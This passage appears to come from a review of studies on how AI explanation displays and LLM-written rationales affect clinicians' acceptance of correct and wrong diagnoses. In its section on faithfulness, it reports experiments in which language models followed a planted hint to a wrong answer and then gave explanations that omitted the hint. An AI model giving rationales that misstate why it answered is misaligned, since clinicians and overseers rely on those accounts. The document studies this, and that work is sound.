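In the trial, the AI's advice was right for 75% of patients (q = 0.75). Clinicians' overall accuracy was therefore 0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6% = 75.5% with boxes and 0.75 × 85.3% + 0.25 × 26.1% = 70.5% with prototypes. For every 100 patients, boxes led to 5.6 fewer mistakes than prototypes among the 75 with right advice and 0.6 more among the 25 with wrong advice.

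This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If an AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and its correct advice mostly concerned minor findings, a mistake after wrong advice would do more harm than one after right advice. The next table shows the total harm per 100 patients when a mistake after right advice counts as 1.

| Harm of a mistake after wrong advice | Boxes | Prototype images |
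|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 101 | 103 |
| 9 | 177 | 177 |
| 15 | 292 | 288 |

Boxes are better unless mistakes after wrong advice are at least nine times as harmful as mistakes after right advice. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a 2.5-point difference in accuracy with wrong advice, which could be due to chance. If boxes really reduced that accuracy by 11 points, the threshold would be only about 2. The threshold also rises with the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would be about 57 based on the trial's estimates, so a display that encourages agreement is easier to justify when the AI is very accurate.

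### Heatmaps that should have exposed a biased model

ChestAId's wrong advice had no common cause. A real model may instead fail consistently because it has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. Heatmaps should be best at revealing this kind of failure. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built models with this fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, with heatmaps that highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another diagnosed heart failure in overweight people, and its heatmaps marked body fat.

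In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging enough oxygen or carbon dioxide. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

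Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The next table shows how it changed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each patient required three judgements, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. The Hospitalist reports that the loss without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. At these rates, the harm from biased predictions would cancel the benefit of the standard model if about one patient in five received one.

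Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Both estimated effects of the heatmaps are positive, as one would hope from explanation B in the first table, but the improvement with the biased model could easily be due to chance. The trial was still large enough to rule out a full recovery, since even the top of the interval is less than two thirds of the loss.

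Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers gave several reasons why participants did not. Nearly 67% were unaware that AI models can be systematically biased. Clinicians may also need more experience and training with such explanations, and an image may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

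Lack of awareness is a plausible reason, but awareness alone might not be enough. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs may still blame the mapping method instead of the model, especially if the prediction fits the patient's symptoms. The researchers suggest that text descriptions might work better. However, AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that good written rationales may also increase reliance on incorrect suggestions.

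### A better result for heatmaps in mammography

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found a large protective effect. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's recommendations, then with recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks.

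According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them when it appeared before their own decision. They abandoned a correct first answer in 61 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them when the advice appeared afterwards. The effect is smaller after statistical adjustment. For advice shown first, the adjusted effect corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, rather than to the 18% in the raw figures.

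Altering the AI's recommendations may have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers changed the recommendation but apparently not the heatmap, which would still have shown what the AI responded to in making its original recommendation. A radiologist could notice that a faint, diffuse map did not fit an alarming category. When a network makes a real mistake, the map and the recommendation come from the same faulty calculation, so they may fit together well. It is similarly unclear how closely the falsified probabilities in dermatology resemble real errors.

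The heatmap session also came last for every radiologist. By then they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with altered advice for a whole session, so they may have become more sceptical of it. AuntMinnieEurope reports that accuracy on unaltered cases was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, but gives no figure for advice alone, so we can't tell from this whether the heatmaps also made radiologists reject right advice more often.

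In a larger mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The experiment used hand-designed explanations, so the result does not transfer directly to Grad-CAM, but it included about fifteen times as many radiologists as the smaller one, in separate groups.

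### More explanation and high compliance

Ud Din and colleagues cite two other experiments in their review as evidence that explanations make clinicians accept an AI's mistakes. In one, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using increasingly detailed displays, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location to maps that also showed confidence. The clinicians were less accurate with the added detail than with the AI's answer alone. They also found the more detailed displays harder to understand, and their trust did not change significantly.

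Accuracy may have fallen because clinicians rejected more correct advice, rather than because they accepted more mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues also describe the result as a decrease in diagnostic agreement, and if this means agreement with the AI, the problem could be under-reliance. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases in a two-way diagnosis, and clinicians follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they follow it 90% of the time, they are right in 74% of cases. If a confusing display reduces that to 80% of the time, they are right in only 68% of cases, although they accept fewer of the AI's mistakes. In a related paper on confidence, Rezaeian and colleagues showed the displays in a fixed order, with different images for each. If this experiment did the same, harder images or fatigue could also explain the fall in accuracy.

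The other experiment, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), involved ten clinicians and an AI that predicted whether patients needed to be in hospital. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed 86% of predictions, which they interpret as uncritical acceptance. In one passage they say the figure refers to deliberately misclassified cases, and in another to AI predictions across all explanation formats.

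If clinicians followed 86% of wrong predictions, the explanations failed to protect them, but if the 86% covers all predictions, it could be harmless. For example, when an AI is right 90% of the time, clinicians who follow 95% of its right predictions and 5% of its wrong ones follow 86% overall. To show that explanations caused the compliance, the researchers would also need the rate for the same predictions shown without explanations.

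### When the AI marks nothing

A box can also affect how clinicians read the parts of an image outside it, or an image with no box. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to judge from chest X-rays whether 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read every X-ray four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with "normal" or "abnormal" labels that they believed came from AI programs. Twelve labels were wrong, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal.

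In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal. In one of the two earlier sessions with AI, the radiologists were told that the AI result would not be saved in the patient's file. The analysis covers five of the six radiologists because one had not fully believed the cover story.

| Errors on the wrongly labelled cases | Cancers missed | Needless CT scans |
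|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did a lot of harm in every condition. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that boxes reduced this harm, because radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than without them (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04). The fall in needless scans was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). When the label was correctly "abnormal", radiologists also recommended a scan for more of the patients with cancer if a box was shown.

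The reduction in missed cancers is puzzling, because the four cancers labelled normal had no box in any condition. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the unmarked ones. But the box session was also the fourth time the radiologists had read the same X-rays. Four cancers and five radiologists make only 20 readings, so the two percentages correspond to about seven and four missed cancers. If only three readings changed, all in the same direction, a simple paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the published 0.04 depends heavily on the statistical model.

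Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found the opposite tendency with commercial software. Ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with AI. The software marked every region it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The study did not compare display formats, so it can't show whether another display would have done less harm.

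Readers apparently treated an unmarked region as clear. They also moved their eyes to new points slightly less often on these cancers, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interpret this as less searching when the AI failed to highlight the right area. A region scored 9 looks the same on this display as one scored 0, so the absence of a mark can seem more reassuring than the underlying score.

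False marks had the reverse effect, raising median specificity from 21% to 39% on 14 mammograms that the AI had marked in women without cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, with three marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did with AI. A mark with a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. If so, classifying such marks as wrong advice is misleading, because a 10% score on a healthy breast can be well calibrated.

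The readers may also have become less inclined to call women back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. If unmarked cancers are the main problem, a lower cut-off would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but readers take longer when there are more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Arguing for two opposing diagnoses

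Most explanations support only the diagnosis the AI scores highest, so wrong advice comes with an argument for it and none against it. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested what they call a judicial display, which shows the clinician evidence for and against a diagnosis and leaves them to decide, as a judge would. Gradient heatmaps could supply such evidence because software can calculate one for any diagnosis, not just the highest-scoring one.

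Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians were more accurate with the judicial display than with a standard single prediction, and that their trust better matched whether the AI was right. Six studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect against AI mistakes. Only this one and the spine experiment by Cabitza and colleagues had positive results, and the gain in accuracy in the spine experiment was not statistically significant. The favourable evidence therefore comes from one research group and very few doctors.

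Presenting both sides could also make clinicians doubt correct advice, because software can highlight something in support of almost any diagnosis, and the argument for the wrong one may be persuasive. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and clinicians shown a single prediction are right in 90% of the cases the AI gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong, or 79% overall. With opposing arguments, the figures might be 80% and 70%, or 78% overall. Average accuracy would hardly change, but clinicians would catch twice as many of the AI's mistakes and reject more of its correct advice.

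## Reader studies of written explanations from language models

Neurosurgeons who saw heatmaps wanted to know what a coloured area was and why it mattered. A written rationale can answer both questions. But language models can write a fluent rationale for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one, so whether rationales help depends on what clinicians do when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Short answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

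*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of written output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses for 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

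One group saw a short answer, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential, a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a brief comment on each. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The next table shows each group's gain over the 24 radiologists who had no AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Output | Radiologists | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy |
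|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential | 30 | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the differential (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. They also published how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which allows a direct test of this conclusion. For the differential, GPT-4's diagnosis is the first one on the list.

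| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Differential | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, and far more often with either than with the differential. The percentages and group sizes imply that they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 readings with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and 34 of 120 with the short answer (28.3%). When GPT-4 was right, they agreed with it in 92.4% of readings with step-by-step reasoning and 88.9% with the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore have made them slightly more likely to accept correct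 advice, but there is no sign that it helped them catch more mistakes than the short answer did.

Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). This suggests they were not checking the reasoning, since errors in it should have made them hesitate.

The 80.0% for the differential is the most worrying figure in the study. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses not on it. The comments may add to this, because they include reasons against the alternatives as well as for the first choice. The list also ranked the diagnoses without the percentages that an image classifier can supply, so radiologists could not see when the first diagnosis was rated only slightly more likely than the second.

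The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before they saw the output, and some may have made the same mistake without AI. GPT-4's mistakes also differed between formats.

### Did the format help, or the diagnosis?

Spitzer and colleagues produced the three formats by giving GPT-4 a different prompt for each, and the prompts changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. In one case, a woman had a mass in a blind eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step output gave the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The differential listed five diagnoses, with "metastatic carcinoma" first and no mention of melanoma. Radiologists who saw the differential in that case therefore received worse advice as well as a different format.

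GPT-4 was right on 16 of 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the short answer. If radiologists accept right advice about nine times in ten, the one extra right answer could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

The researchers tried several ways to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 compared with the short answer (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the format itself helped. But the adjustment gives every correct GPT-4 diagnosis the same weight, although a correct diagnosis helps more on a case that radiologists usually get wrong.

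They also ran a separate comparison on the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The published percentages imply that there were just eight such cases, and GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all of them. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It does, but the groups received different advice in those cases, so they can't show what the format contributed. Without wrong diagnoses, the comparison also can't show whether any format protects against them.

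The paper reports that, after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081). But it gives the same figures for a comparison with the group without AI. One of the two is probably a misprint, so the adjusted result is weak evidence.

The study used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and the radiologists took part in late 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a differential diagnosis may suit a more accurate model. A fair test of format would fix one diagnosis for each case, including some wrong ones, and present it with each kind of explanation.

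### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this design. An image classifier made all the diagnoses, but participants saw different displays. Some saw only the diagnosis and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4.

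In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or moles. The classifier was right on ten of each person's 12 images. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
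| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written rationale helped readers most when the classifier was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Overall, it produced a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone, but only because the classifier was right so often. At these rates, the rationale would do worse than the diagnosis and confidence alone if the classifier were right on fewer than about 58% of images.

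Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with a written rationale than with a heatmap, and 9 points better than with similar images. Being persuaded helped them because the diagnosis was right, but it suggests that they were not judging the quality of the text. One rationale for a wrong melanoma prediction pointed out that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match, which was true of the mole and is a textbook warning sign of melanoma.

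In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of them showing one of four skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of images without AI, and AI output raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the plain diagnosis and 17.7 with the written rationale, which fits the claim in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better.

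Xu and colleagues also found that wrong AI output barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and they conclude that expertise protected them. The data only weakly support this conclusion. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If they were right on 11.5% of these without AI, all 153 together would have given only about 44 correct answers, or about 11 per display, so wrong output could not have lowered their accuracy much.

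The low starting accuracy also distorts the comparison between physicians and the 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. A physician who ignored the AI but diagnosed 11.5% of images correctly would have about a three in four chance of counting as deferential, just by misdiagnosing the two or three images that the AI got wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects skill, so it is unsurprising that deferential physicians had also been less accurate before they saw the AI output.

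The same problem affects a warning about the order of displays. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that physicians were particularly deferential when they saw written explanations before making their own diagnosis. The share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher in this group than among those who diagnosed first. The eight groups averaged 19 physicians each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders.

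One result favours the written rationale. Physicians who saw it had a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI. Knowing when to doubt their own diagnosis could help them decide when to refer a patient. But the correlation without AI may have been low partly because almost all the unaided diagnoses were wrong.

### Persuasive rationales in chest imaging

An experiment led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, provides better evidence that expertise protects clinicians. AuntMinnie reports that ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions and rationales from one of two models. GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right on 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right on 27%.

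The difference does not show how much the written description helped, because the model changed too. The more accurate system also relied on a radiologist to find and describe the abnormality first, which is a large part of the diagnostic work.

Song and colleagues scored the quality of each rationale and related the scores to how readers responded. An odds ratio above 1 means a response became more common.

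| | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Better rationale: reader rejects right advice | 0.79 |
| Better rationale: reader accepts wrong advice | 1.71 |
| More expert reader: accepts wrong advice | 0.54 |
| More confident reader: accepts wrong advice | 0.80 |

Suppose that readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Under these ratios, a better rationale would lower the rejection rate to 25% and raise the acceptance rate to 42%. If the model is right on 76 of 100 cases, readers would reject about 3.6 fewer right suggestions and accept about 2.9 more wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancel. If it is right on only 27, they would reject about 1.3 fewer right suggestions and accept about 9 more wrong ones.

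In one case, a woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. The rationale scored 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion, but the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

The case also shows why the odds ratios may overstate how far a good rationale misleads people. A model can most easily write a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis when that disease resembles the correct one, and in such cases readers might have made the same mistake from the images alone. Song and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion, so the effect of the text is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case.

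Readers were more likely to use the suggestions well when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). Good use presumably means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Confidence made less difference for experts. High confidence may simply mark the easier cases, as in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment.

### The same reasons in four layouts

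A written explanation can also appear as a diagram or a table. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts for the reasons given by a simulated AI that doctors consult through a chat window: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with highlighted key words. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing from three possible diagnoses for each. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong.

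| Layout | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

Layout did not detectably affect accuracy, which was too high to improve much. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, a difference of about nine answers in 440. The cases were probably too easy to show whether any layout helps doctors reject a wrong diagnosis, and Chu and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI suggestions.

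Doctors rated their trust more than a point higher with highlighted text than with the table, although both layouts presented the same kind of evidence and the doctors were equally accurate with each. Those who preferred highlighted text said it was the most familiar format, so a designer who chose a layout by its trust ratings would be selecting partly for familiarity. The doctors also responded to the AI's mistakes, and their trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72 when it became less reliable.

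Doctors were faster with the decision tree than with the table when the AI was more reliable (79 versus 85 seconds), but slower when it was less reliable (107 versus 91 seconds). They may have spent the extra time checking the tree's branches, but the study did not record what they looked at.

### Why a rationale may not describe how the AI reached its answer

A clinician who reads "irregular border, several colours, therefore melanoma" may assume that the border and the colours led the AI to its diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader, whether or not it is faithful.

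In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the written rationales could be faithful to the classifier's reasoning only by coincidence. The classifier chose the diagnosis, and the researchers then sent that diagnosis to GPT-4V, which had no access to the classifier's calculations, and asked for a supporting explanation. If the classifier had relied on a ruler lying beside the lesion, the rationale would still have described borders and colours. Adding text in this way would also not have revealed the flaw in the model that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age, because the rationale would probably have cited something in the lungs.

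When one language model produces both the diagnosis and the rationale, the two may be more closely connected, but this is not guaranteed. A model that gives the diagnosis first then generates a rationale to fit it. If the reasoning comes first, the diagnosis can depend on it, but also depends directly on everything in the prompt, including details the reasoning omits. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of the prompt changed a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

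Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint, but chose the wrong option 74% to 85% of the time with it. The hint appeared in almost none of the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini, and in about half of those from Claude. Because the hint had changed the answers, explanations that gave only medical reasons were unfaithful. A clinical equivalent might be a referral letter that suggests a wrong diagnosis, which the model repeats and then justifies with findings from the scan.

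Another kind of test removes the evidence that an explanation cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They deleted these concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues found a lower rate, about 10%, when they removed single reasoning steps.

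These low rates are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever at least two of three signs are present: fever, cough and a white patch on the X-ray. If a patient has all three, deleting any one doesn't change the diagnosis, so none counts as a cause in the test, even though the model used them all. If a patient has only two, deleting either changes the diagnosis.

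This could also explain why deletions changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Models tend to get a question right when several clues point to the same answer, so no single clue is essential. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how sensitive the answer is, not what happens inside the model.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models with those of an expert panel. Over 3,033 pairs of cases and models, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. This does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although the paper argues that it does. A model that found the diagnosis by a shortcut could still follow it with textbook reasons and score well on both.

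The correlation suggests that a rationale can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis. If sound reasons usually accompany right diagnoses, a clinician can check whether the irregular border cited in a rationale is present and whether it favours melanoma. However, the models' rationales were scored with the panel's reasoning available, which a clinician would not have. The readers in Seoul often accepted good arguments for wrong diagnoses.

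Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should stop offering step-by-step reasoning as an explanation. In their view, text that resembles human thought makes software seem like a mind worth deferring to. They did not test this conceptual argument on clinicians. Xu and colleagues' results with lay participants fit the argument, but Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer.

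## Interviews, comprehension tests, eye-tracking and use in clinics

Most reader studies record the diagnosis a clinician gives after seeing a display, but not whether the clinician wanted the display, understood it or looked at it. Interviews, comprehension tests and eye-tracking can provide this information and may explain why a display fails. Their results need careful interpretation, though, because what clinicians say about a display can differ from what they do with it.

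### What radiologists ask for

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mainly in Thailand, about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. All the radiologists had used such software daily for four years. Both groups regarded a heatmap and a confidence level as the basic requirements, but individual radiologists valued them differently. One said she trusted the AI more when it showed its confidence, while another cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level.

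Some radiologists also wanted to know how the software calculates its confidence and which findings it is good and bad at. One wanted the software to hide or flag findings, such as tuberculosis, that depend on the patient's history when it has only the X-ray.

Radiologists did not want all of this on the screen at once. One found it annoying when the software produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding, and another wanted each coloured area on a combined heatmap labelled with its finding. A single labelled image might satisfy both. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also cite a usability test in which AI assistance lengthened reporting by 14 seconds per X-ray, or 33%, largely because radiologists were reviewing heatmaps. The increase was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it would add about seven minutes a day for the interviewed radiologists, who each read around 31 chest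 X-rays daily.

Several radiologists described the same routine of reading the X-ray, forming a diagnosis, looking at the AI output, and returning to the X-ray wherever the two differ. One compared this to "playing a spot-the-difference game". Many wanted to switch the heatmap on only after their own reading. Sequential reader studies come closer to this routine than experiments that show the AI output from the start. But people tend to describe their work as they think it should be done, and interviews can't show how often radiologists skip the second look at the X-ray on a busy day.

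Most participants believed that clinicians more often trust AI too little than too much. This fits the low weight that radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave to AI probabilities, but it is weak confirmation, because a radiologist would have to learn which of the rejected findings were real to notice under-reliance. Participants also described over-reliance, including new graduates who accept AI output without question and doctors who are afraid to disagree with it.

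Explanations seem to matter most to clinicians when they disagree with the AI, according to a 2024 synthesis of qualitative research, *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Some clinicians in these studies cared less about explanations, pointing out that nobody asks them to explain their own diagnoses.

### A popular format that still came with many errors

A survey can both ask clinicians to rate a format and test what they do when the AI is wrong. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants AI diagnoses of chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation or none. They call the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. The next table gives average ratings out of 5 for some formats.

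| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Survey participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on three of the four questions, whereas the radiologists in Thailand considered heatmaps essential. Experience may explain the difference, since only 12% of the survey participants specialized in radiology and 63% said they had little or no experience of AI-based diagnosis. The two groups also had different heatmaps in mind, because the interviewers showed the radiologists no example and asked about the software they already used.

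The survey showed each format with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe report that, across all formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. The survey did not test participants without AI, so some might have made the same mistakes on their own.

Participants gave the most false diagnoses with the heatmap. Even with the box and report, the format they liked best, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. These percentages correspond to 21 and 13 of 66 answers, which suggests they include answers to both the correct and incorrect AI diagnoses. If all 21 false answers followed the incorrect AI diagnosis, it misled 64% of the participants. We can't tell from the survey which format misleads doctors most, because a format with only one incorrect diagnosis may look bad just because that case was hard.

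### Understanding a display and feeling that one does

Clinicians may call a display clear because they have misread it without noticing. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of retinal scans used to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians' understanding varied considerably across six types of AI output, and that clinicians often overestimated how well they understood them.

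Ud Din and colleagues call the participants ophthalmologists, but only ten were ophthalmic specialists. Ten more were ophthalmic practitioners and seven were oncologists. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the oncologists' unfamiliarity with retinal scans rather than confusion about how the AI analysis was displayed.

Confidence figures are particularly easy to misread. An AI expert in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap is correctly placed. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia 90%" beside a red patch on the left lung might think there is a 90% chance of pneumonia in that spot, but the number refers to the whole image. In the usability test, radiologists were unsure how to interpret confidence values and asked which levels were clinically meaningful. Clinicians who don't know what a number means have a reason to give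 it little weight, even if it is well calibrated.

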